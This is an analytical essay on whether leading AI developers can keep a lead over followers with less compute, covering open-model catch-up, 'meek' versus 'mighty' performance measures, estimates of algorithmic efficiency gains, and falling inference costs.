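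The study also reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of July 2026 activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably less loyal than most customers. Still, their behaviour is bad news for a leader that hopes to keep customers after losing its technical advantage.

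*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting worry among investors that competition could destroy the leaders' profit margins if open models remain good enough at a fraction of the price. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. A leader in this position would have to keep improving to keep its customers, and it would lose its lead if it stopped spending.

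The companies that own the chips may do better than those that build the models, because owners can rent their chips to whichever developer is ahead. By Epoch AI's count, five chip owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Using a lead to build defences

The main objection to the concentration view is that a leader who is far ahead may still be unable to stop others from reaching a dangerous level of capability. Sheehan and Winter-Levy wrote in support of chip controls, but Winter-Levy thought it unlikely that any state would keep a lasting monopoly on extremely powerful AI. Heim and Huang also accept that capabilities will inevitably spread, and say that controls "buy valuable time" but must be combined with stronger defences.

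According to Pilz and colleagues, developers that reach a dangerous ability first can use that time to warn the government and to protect others with their better models before weaker models with the same ability spread. For example, a developer whose model is good at finding software flaws can find and report them before attackers have a model that can do the same. More compute helps even if the attackers' model is equally good, because the leader can run far more copies.

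Something like this happened with encryption in December 2026. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find theoretical results about the mathematics underlying two new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and published them. One result was an algorithm that would in theory solve some of the underlying problems faster than known methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. According to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic had shown the results in draft to outside experts and found no practical threat to existing systems.

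Three American agencies then urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption sooner. Mint's *Anthropic's AI research rattles encryption debate* reports that the agencies had consulted technology companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent advances in AI, but were concerned about what later models might do. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

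The case supports the reply, since a leader reached the results first and defenders heard about them before anyone could mount an attack. It also shows how limited a defence can be, because new encryption does nothing for messages that someone has already intercepted. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Anthropic said that its results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics both new standards rely on, although it still considered the standards two of the strongest available.

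Other abilities may leave defenders worse off. Even with a very good model of proteins, defenders may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker model. The largest compute holders also won't always be the first to develop a dangerous ability. AlphaFold, an early system for predicting the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A university could train a dangerous biological model of that size, and the largest compute holders would have no head start.

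Defenders may also have little time before open models catch up with restricted ones. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, the Chinese developer Z.ai said in 2026 that its open-source GLM-5.3 had neared Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with restricted access, at finding software vulnerabilities. This was the developer's own account of one test, but broader measures also show a short gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the best of them 93 days behind in early December. A company can repair its own software in that time, but replacing encryption across the internet will take much longer.

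A leader must also be willing to use its lead. Pilz and colleagues doubt that developers will build defences for everyone else unprompted, and suggest that governments may have to pay them to do it. Reporting a flaw takes a developer little time, but testing a new model for longer or delaying its release uses up some of the lead. Amodei has since argued that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room" to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington with similar views how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she suspects that they would always want a larger lead before using any of it.

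## Whether reaching a level or staying ahead is what counts

How large a lead anyone needs depends on what the lead is for. If a follower's AI system already does a job well enough, the leader's slightly better system adds little, but the same small difference can decide a contest between the two.

Two papers from one research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology model this mathematically. The first predicts that a developer with a small, fixed budget will nearly catch up with the largest spenders. The second finds that this prediction holds for only some performance measures.

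### A gap that opens and then closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a follower that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run with a leader that begins with the same $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. ("Meek" models are those built on a small budget.) The paper measures both by their loss, which is their error in predicting text. Loss falls as effective compute, C, rises:

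L = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in C cuts the first term by about 30%. The second term is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly.

Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers get these gains, so the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.92, a year. The leader also spends more, so its effective compute grows by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14. At the paper's rate of 10^17 operations per dollar, both start from 10^20 FLOP, where the first term of the formula is 0.85. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the floor, and the gap after t years is

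gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Leader's spending divided by follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 110 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because its error falls faster, and the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. The gap then narrows because the leader has already removed most of the error it can. After ten years, the leader's loss is 0.014 above the floor, while the follower's is 0.10 above it.

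The last row is unrealistic, since the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on a training run, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. But if the leader stopped raising its spending earlier, that would only help the follower catch up. According to the paper, stopping the increases after five years would hardly change the gap, because the leader already gains so little from spending more.

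The timing depends heavily on the exponent. Using an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155 moves the peak to roughly ten years, which would give a leader much longer to benefit from its advantage.

It is also unclear whether a gap of 0.09 is small. The paper suggests judging by how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. By the paper's formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the gap is widest and about 30 after ten years. A person would need far more, but the two models are still distinguishable.

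### What the paper's own data show

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* also considers people who run models rather than train them. It assumes that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. The compute needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of its size, so a model nine times as large takes about 81 times as much compute to train. The user therefore catches up much faster than the $1,000 developer. The gap closes completely once the user can afford to run the leader's model, provided that the leader sells it.

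The data fit this prediction fairly well. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best models at any price.

For training, the paper had no direct compute figures, so it used the parameter counts of open models as a rough substitute. The gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or even growing. It was widest in 2023 and 2024, whereas the theory predicted a peak around 2027 for models of that size. The paper calls this evidence inconclusive. Its data end in spring 2025, and it appeared as a workshop poster, so the result is better treated as a theory with some support than as an established trend.

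The evidence on prices has a weakness too. No model can score above 100% on MMLU-Pro, so the gap on that test will close as long as the cheaper models keep improving, whatever happens to abilities the test does not cover.

The theory is also about predicting a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error on problems, or on text that other models have written, and a model may learn skills this way that human text doesn't contain. The floor of 1.7 doesn't measure how far such skills can go. The paper notes this limitation and leaves open whether its conclusions would apply.

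### Meek and mighty measures

Three of the people behind the first paper returned to the problem a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which other measures of performance behave like loss. They consider any measure P that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Both developers start from C_0. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. The measure is **meek** if, for every choice of a, b and C_0 (with b > a > 1),

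P(b^t C_0) − P(a^t C_0) → 0 as t → ∞

In words, the leader's advantage eventually vanishes even though its advantage in compute keeps growing. If this isn't true, the measure is **mighty**.

Every bounded measure of performance is meek. As effective compute grows, performance never falls and can't pass the bound, so it approaches some highest level. Both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both approach that same level and the difference between them goes to zero. The leader only gets close to it sooner. This applies to every test scored from 0 to 100%, and also to loss, because loss can't fall below its floor.

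An unbounded measure can be either meek or mighty. With the growth rates above, the leader's effective compute grows each year by nearly the square of the follower's factor, since 14 is close to 3.92 × 3.92. The result therefore depends on the benefit of squaring an already enormous amount of compute. The measure is meek if that benefit shrinks to zero as compute grows, and mighty if it always stays above some fixed positive amount.

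Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure that grows regularly enough is meek if and only if P(C) / log log C tends to zero, meaning that the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The boundary is log log C because squaring C always adds the same amount to it. With natural logarithms, log log C rises only from about 3.8 at 10^20 FLOP to 4.5 at 10^40 FLOP.

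Whether the performance gap keeps growing depends on how performance is measured. If performance equals log log C, the gap settles at log(log b / log a), or about 0.66 for the growth rates above. If performance rises with log C, the gap widens by the same amount every year. If performance rises with a power of C, the gap widens by more each year.

All this assumes that the leader keeps raising its spending faster than the follower. If the leader always had a hundred times the follower's effective compute, the gap would stay constant on a measure that follows log C and shrink toward zero on one that follows log log C.

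### The same ability on two scales

The same ability can often be measured on both a bounded and an unbounded scale. Suppose a follower's model handles 99% of customer orders correctly and a leader's handles 99.9%. Their accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, differs by only 0.9 percentage points. But out of a million orders, the follower's model gets 10,000 wrong and the leader's gets 1,000 wrong. A customer who measures progress by tenfold cuts in failures will see the leader as one step ahead, and that measure has no upper limit.

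Fogelson and colleagues suspect that a scale without a ceiling is often more fundamental than one with a ceiling. If each token carries a small risk of error and that risk falls as a power of compute, the logarithm of one over the error rate rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The general capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also rises with the logarithm of compute. Both measures keep rising after the test scores behind them level off near their maximum.

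Buyers may still not care about the unbounded scale. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where a model can't improve further, from practical ones, where further improvement benefits nobody. For example, an application that responds to a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words more accurately. Technical ceilings seem to be rarer, since the only one Pilz and colleagues cite from research on scaling appeared in a simplified experiment.

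### How long a task a model can finish

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use an AI system. One checks the system's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants the system to work alone for as long as possible. The share of checks that find correct code can't exceed 100%, but the time the system can work alone has no obvious limit.

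Suppose a task consists of n steps, each step fails with probability e, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is (1 − e)^n. Setting that equal to a required success probability q and solving for n gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln(q) / e

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. A model that fails on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5%, a gain of only half a percentage point in accuracy, raises that to about 138 steps.

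Fogelson and colleagues apply this idea to a real measure of task length from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a leader that keeps raising its spending and a follower that stays at the budget where both began. Their formulas give these results:

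| Years since both began | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Follower's success on a one-hour task | Leader's task length | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 80 minutes |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | about 1,300 hours | 18 hours |

Between the two rows, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 7, while the gap in task length grows from about 10 hours to about 1,300. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. Both sets come from the same assumed trend, based on the doubling time of about seven months that METR measured in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

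The formula for steps simplifies how real models behave. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived it by assuming a constant error rate and no self-correction. The paper then tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number attached, and had to keep a running total as the experimenters named one word after another. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best ordinary model tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

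The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models lasted much longer, which supports the concentration view, but their earlier mistakes still led to more. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best.

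The evidence from longer, more realistic tasks is less settled. Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if the error rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR measured shorter lengths for 80% success, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant error rate and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such data alone don't establish this. If tasks differ in difficulty, models fail the hard ones early, so the average risk of failure seems to fall even when it is constant within every task.

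This matters most for work that needs high reliability. Ord compares two curves that fit the data about equally well, but the task length for 99% success on one is a twentieth of that on the other. It matters less for whether task length is bounded, because METR found that the lengths for 50% and 80% success were doubling at almost the same rate.

A leading developer may not be able to secure a lasting lead by using more compute to let a finished model work longer. Fogelson and colleagues note that METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete show sharply diminishing returns to such compute.

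### Chess engines and their opponents

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the share of points each will win. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 242 more Elo points. Better algorithms may account for part of this gain, because they arrived over the same decades. In July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, was rated 3547, while the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

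By the standard Elo formula, that 665-point difference means Stockfish should win about 98% of the points against Carlsen at his best. Adding 242 points would raise its share to 99.5%, and another 242 would raise it to 99.9%, so more compute soon makes almost no difference to the result. Beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion, took a supercomputer in 1997. Today a cheap phone can beat anyone, so a person who wants a program that beats humans at chess has no reason to own a large compute stock.

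When two programs play each other and one has ten times the other's compute, its 242-point Elo lead gives it an expected score of about 80%. A lead of that size gives the same score however strong both programs become, so on this measure the weaker program never catches up, even if it improves enormously.

Even this advantage could reach a limit if both chess programs came close to perfect play. Neither could then improve much further, and games between perfect players might always end in a draw. Researchers have seen signs of such a plateau in simpler games. Markets and wars have no known perfect strategy, so there is less reason to expect a plateau in them.

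### Dangerous abilities and the defender

For some dangerous abilities, it only matters whether a model has reached a certain level. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. As long as the access effect continues, a large compute stock can only give its owner time to prepare before others reach these abilities. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* calls this period a "governance window" and says it also lets a small group gather power.

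Other attacks are contests, in which no fixed level of capability lets an attacker hit enough targets, exploit flaws quickly enough or adapt to any defender. A defender with a better model may therefore keep winning even though the attacker's model improves every year.

But attackers and defenders don't always need the same skill. Fogelson and colleagues point out that one model may be slightly better at finding vulnerabilities, which can help an attacker, while another is better at writing patches or detecting intruders. A leader could be ahead on every test and still have put its effort into the wrong skill.

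Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender's model finds 99% of them, leaving ten. The attacker's weaker model finds 90%. If the two models tend to miss different flaws, the attacker may find nine of the remaining ten, and one could be enough for an attack. If the weaker model finds only flaws that the stronger one also finds, the attacker finds none of the ten. The value of the defender's lead depends much more on how much the flaws they miss overlap than on the gap between 90% and 99%.

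Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies that found no general rule about whether greater investment favours attack or defence, although missiles probably favour the attacker. They think the balance between attack and defence matters most near a performance ceiling, where the defender can no longer rely on having a better model. Its safety then depends on whether the ability itself makes attacking easier than defending.

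The number of capable systems matters too. If one AI system pursuing harmful goals could cause a catastrophe, every additional developer at that level adds risk. But if well-behaved systems can together protect against the harmful ones, wider access might make people safer. Fogelson and colleagues do not say which is more likely.

### How long convergence takes

A prediction that the gap will eventually close may not be much use to a government or a company. Both papers also assume that the follower gets the same improvements in hardware and algorithms as the leader, which it won't if leading developers keep their methods secret.

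The first paper's formula shows how much that matters. Suppose algorithmic progress gives the follower only a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 2.8, while the leader still gets the full benefit. The gap then peaks at about 0.40 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.29 after ten years. If the follower gets no algorithmic progress and benefits only from better hardware, the gap peaks at 0.55 and is 0.49 after ten years.

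Fogelson and colleagues are right that bounded measures eventually converge as long as some progress is shared. But the leader could keep most of its advantage for longer than most governments or companies plan ahead.

Rank can also matter more than the size of the performance gap, as it does in trading and in court. The meek and mighty framework does not cover rewards for rank, because they depend on several developers' performance, not just one's. Chance can reduce the advantage of a small lead. If performance varies from one contest to the next, a developer with a tiny lead over its only rival will win just slightly more than half of the contests.

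The leader must also pay for its growing lead, which is why Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue a singularly important measure of AI capability. If customers settle for cheaper models that are good enough, the leader may be unable to keep raising its spending, and its lead could stop growing even on measures with no ceiling.

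## How fast costs fall, and who receives the savings

The compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year, according to published estimates. These estimates include gains from better algorithms and training data, but not from cheaper chips. If a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute received every improvement, it would need about four years to match the leader's current model at the slowest rate and about one year at the fastest.

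### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied 103 models that use the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and 127 older ones. It fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year. This estimate is now historical, because it covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models.

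The estimate is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 with updated data. The 2024 study's equation treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, an assumption that Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls "clearly false" in the same essay. If the biggest spenders also have the best methods, the equation can't separate the effect of spending from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

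*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6. It places 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, the paper compared models that differ in compute but share a recipe, namely four sizes from each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

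The estimated rate of software progress depends heavily on k, which measures how much models improve with extra compute. Estimating k from the LLaMA 2 models alone gives a rate of 4 times a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20. The LLaMA 3.1 models improved less with extra compute, so software must account for more of the overall progress. With only twelve models to estimate k from, the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

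The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Barnett. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For score levels five points apart, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast it fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold.

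Some of the individual results are implausible. For example, the compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell 30,000-fold a year. One reason is that xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, with an enormous training run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that algorithms had not improved that much in a week.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the results depended on two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress.

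By the end, Scher and Shah nearly agreed. Each predicted how much compute it would take, by late September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from a year earlier that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher's guess implied a twentyfold reduction in compute, and Shah's implied about a thirteenfold reduction. Checking these predictions requires scoring new models on the 2025 version of the index, because its mix of tests changes.

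Ho's best guess, after surveying these estimates, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Matching an old model and building a better one

Scher separates two quantities that people often call by the same name. The first is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which anyone can measure from release dates, scores and compute estimates. The second is how much newer methods improve the best models for a given amount of compute. Measuring this directly would require training a model at today's scale with methods from several years ago, which is too expensive to do just for the comparison.

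Matching can be faster because the follower knows the goal is reachable and can use the leader's model to produce training data. Scher includes models trained this way, while the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate excludes those known to be distilled. Scher's choice is better for predicting when others will reach a dangerous ability, since a real follower would use any help available. But a leader building something new has no stronger model to learn from.

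This distinction explains only part of the gap between 6 and 60. *Rosetta Stone* also measured matching directly, with its own data, and found a median of about 10. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of models, tests and weights.

The estimated rate also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI estimates that the switch to reasoning models cut the training compute needed on some tests roughly tenfold. Spread over two years, that saving is a factor of about 3.2 a year. Combined with threefold yearly progress in pre-training, the total is about tenfold a year. Projecting this rate forward assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

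Newer tests also make progress look faster. The index Scher used gives weight to tasks that require software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. An old model may score badly because its developer had other goals, and part of the measured progress would then reflect only a change in goals.

Barnett's range of 3 to 60 combines the two quantities. The 3 dates from before 2024 and covers pre-training alone, while the 60 is for matching existing models. His worry about small clusters concerns a fixed, dangerous ability, so rates for matching are more relevant. That favours the faster end of his range, though probably not the very top.

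### How long a hundredfold gap lasts

Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's training compute and never gets more. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the follower can match the leader's current model after ln(100) / ln(r) years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years if the follower receives the whole gain | Years if it receives half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
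| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Scher's median | 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Scher's weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

"Half" here means half as many orders of magnitude, so when the leader's methods become 100 times as efficient, the follower's become 10 times as efficient, which always doubles the wait.

The uncertainty within a single estimate can be greater than the differences between estimates. The follower might catch up in 1.2 years or never across the *Rosetta Stone* range of 1 to 50. If chips also provided 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and the follower kept spending the same amount, the wait in the top row would fall from 4.2 years to 3.2.

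The assumption that the follower receives the whole gain affects the rows differently. Scher measured what the most efficient developers achieved, so his rates already include any slowdown from secrets they lacked. But the most efficient developer often changes from one score level to the next, so any particular follower will probably wait longer than his rates imply. The estimates of 3 and 6 describe average progress among many developers or among the leaders, and a follower could fall well short of either.

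### Methods that pay only at large scale

A follower may know a method and still gain little from it, because the method works well only in large training runs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model with and without various methods and compared how many steps each version needed to reach the same error. A multiplier of 2 means that a method halves the compute needed, and one below 1 means the method increases it.

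| Method | Multiplier in the smaller model | Multiplier in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the three methods in the top row as useful at every scale. These methods stabilise the numbers inside the network, encode word order and make better use of a chip's memory. The paper classifies the other two methods, which simplify the step in which a transformer relates each word to others, as useful mainly at large scale.

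These results support the classification only weakly. The combined gain from the methods that should work at every scale fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, these methods would help small developers most. The two large-scale methods improved, but neither saved compute. The figure for sparse attention also conflicts with the paper's data, which show a lower error for sparse attention than for the standard version of the larger model. By the paper's formula, that should give a multiplier above 1.

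For bigger models, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published comparisons. These gave multipliers of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Josephson, a co-author of the Sanderson paper, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to methods that need large scale in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025).

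*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns against multiplying such figures together. In its experiments, the separate effects of several improvements implied that a small transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but together the improvements made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

The same paper has the best evidence that scale matters. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. To reach a modest level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. The paper then extended these trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP:

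- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and amount of training text saved a further factor of 3.7.
- All the other improvements it counted saved a factor of about 2.6.

Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The paper's discussion still gives gains "in the tens of thousands" for frontier developers, which its own total doesn't support. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement the paper attributes to better hardware over ten years.

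The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". The transformers were also larger and better studied than the LSTMs, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Even if the extrapolation holds, it is weaker evidence about today's followers than it seems, because nearly all serious developers already use transformers. In the paper's comparison of modern and older transformers, the benefit of the newer features hardly changed with scale. The large advantage for big developers came mostly from the invention of the transformer in 2017, and the next important method may not favour them in the same way.

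A follower also doesn't need the largest stock to benefit from large-scale methods. According to Josephson, the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 worked best at scale. Yet DeepSeek trained the model in about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million hours on better chips. DeepSeek's 2,000 chips were evidently enough to benefit from these methods, though a university laboratory may well have too few. The need for scale therefore seems more likely to exclude very small actors than a well-funded company or a state.

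### Methods that developers keep to themselves

The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared progress took roughly a year and a half. That is about 3.5 times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure.

By the study's coefficients, all of the shared progress came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024, with none from then until March 2025. The estimates are rough enough that they could miss a modest gain, and the study leaves out reasoning models, which were the main advance of those months. Developers may also have started to share less.

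The developers with the largest secret efficiency advantages aren't clearly the ones with the most compute. Microsoft used its training compute, mostly on small models, about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as they were. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9 times, but both are so uncertain that either company may have no advantage.

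Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for compute and release period, a developer's models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects specialisation, since a model built for one purpose may do badly on a general test, and some is probably due to luck and experimentation. A follower that obtained a rival's methods might therefore still train a poor model.

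The more a secret technique improves efficiency, the longer followers without it have to wait. The techniques that separated Nvidia from Google were worth a factor of about 10. A follower without them would wait another 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or about ten months if it rises sixteenfold each year. If leaders keep finding new secrets, the follower also progresses more slowly, and the delay grows.

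At the frontier, compute mattered much more than companies' secret techniques. The best score in the data rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues measure this as a rise of 2.5 on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. They attribute 2.9 to greater compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to companies' secret techniques, and subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

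However, the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute looks too high. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, based on estimates from an outside website. The top of Epoch AI's range assumes that OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for five and a half months. Those chips could have performed only about 2.9 × 10^27 operations in that time, even if they ran nonstop at their peak 8-bit speed. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient. But if the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would still contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, and compute remained the main cause.

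The secrets behind these efficiency gains may include better data as well as algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a gain that large, because the two designs are fairly similar. He suggests that much of the progress might come instead from better data, including text that developers have filtered carefully or generated with other models. He thinks that scale-dependent methods matter too, but he isn't sure that either explanation can account for the full gain.

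Followers can get some of this data without a large compute stock. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison in which the efficiency of most older web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three, with a claimed tenfold gain for a newer one, DCLM. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models, and have little reason to publish what they buy. A follower would have to pay for its own data or learn from the leader's model.

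### The price of running a model

The cost of running a finished model falls for partly different reasons than the cost of training one. In its inventor's tests, multi-query attention saved almost no training compute but made text generation about 12 times as fast, because the model had less to keep in memory. It therefore helps someone running many copies of a model much more than someone training one.

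Scher found that the price per token for a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell by a median factor of 37 a year, or 82 when he applied his weights. He also cites an Epoch AI analysis in which prices fell by a factor of 9, 40 or 900 a year, depending on the level of ability.

These figures exaggerate the savings, because newer models often generate many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues that Scher quotes, accounts for this and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that came from competition, which lowers prices without making models cheaper to run, and part from better hardware. After restricting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of hardware, the paper attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

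That last figure is the relevant one for a compute stock, because better new hardware and price wars between model providers don't help existing chips do more work. At threefold a year, the owner can run about three times as many copies of a model of given quality as the year before. A customer who pays by use gets five to ten times as much for the same money and needs no chips, but depends on a supplier that may raise its prices or refuse service.

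The best available results can become more expensive even as reaching a given score gets cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses twenty times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it used for Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one when it reasoned before answering. But it cost more to run, because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token.

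Some of the measured savings in training are therefore costs that developers have moved to whoever runs the model. Scher's rates of 16 to 60 include the better scores from reasoning but not the extra inference compute. He thinks this matters little for dangerous abilities, and cites a study in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost does matter for economically useful tasks at the edge of what models can do. Almost anyone could pay $24 for a single attack, but a company that needed a million results at that price would pay $24 million.

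## How closely developers with less compute follow the leaders

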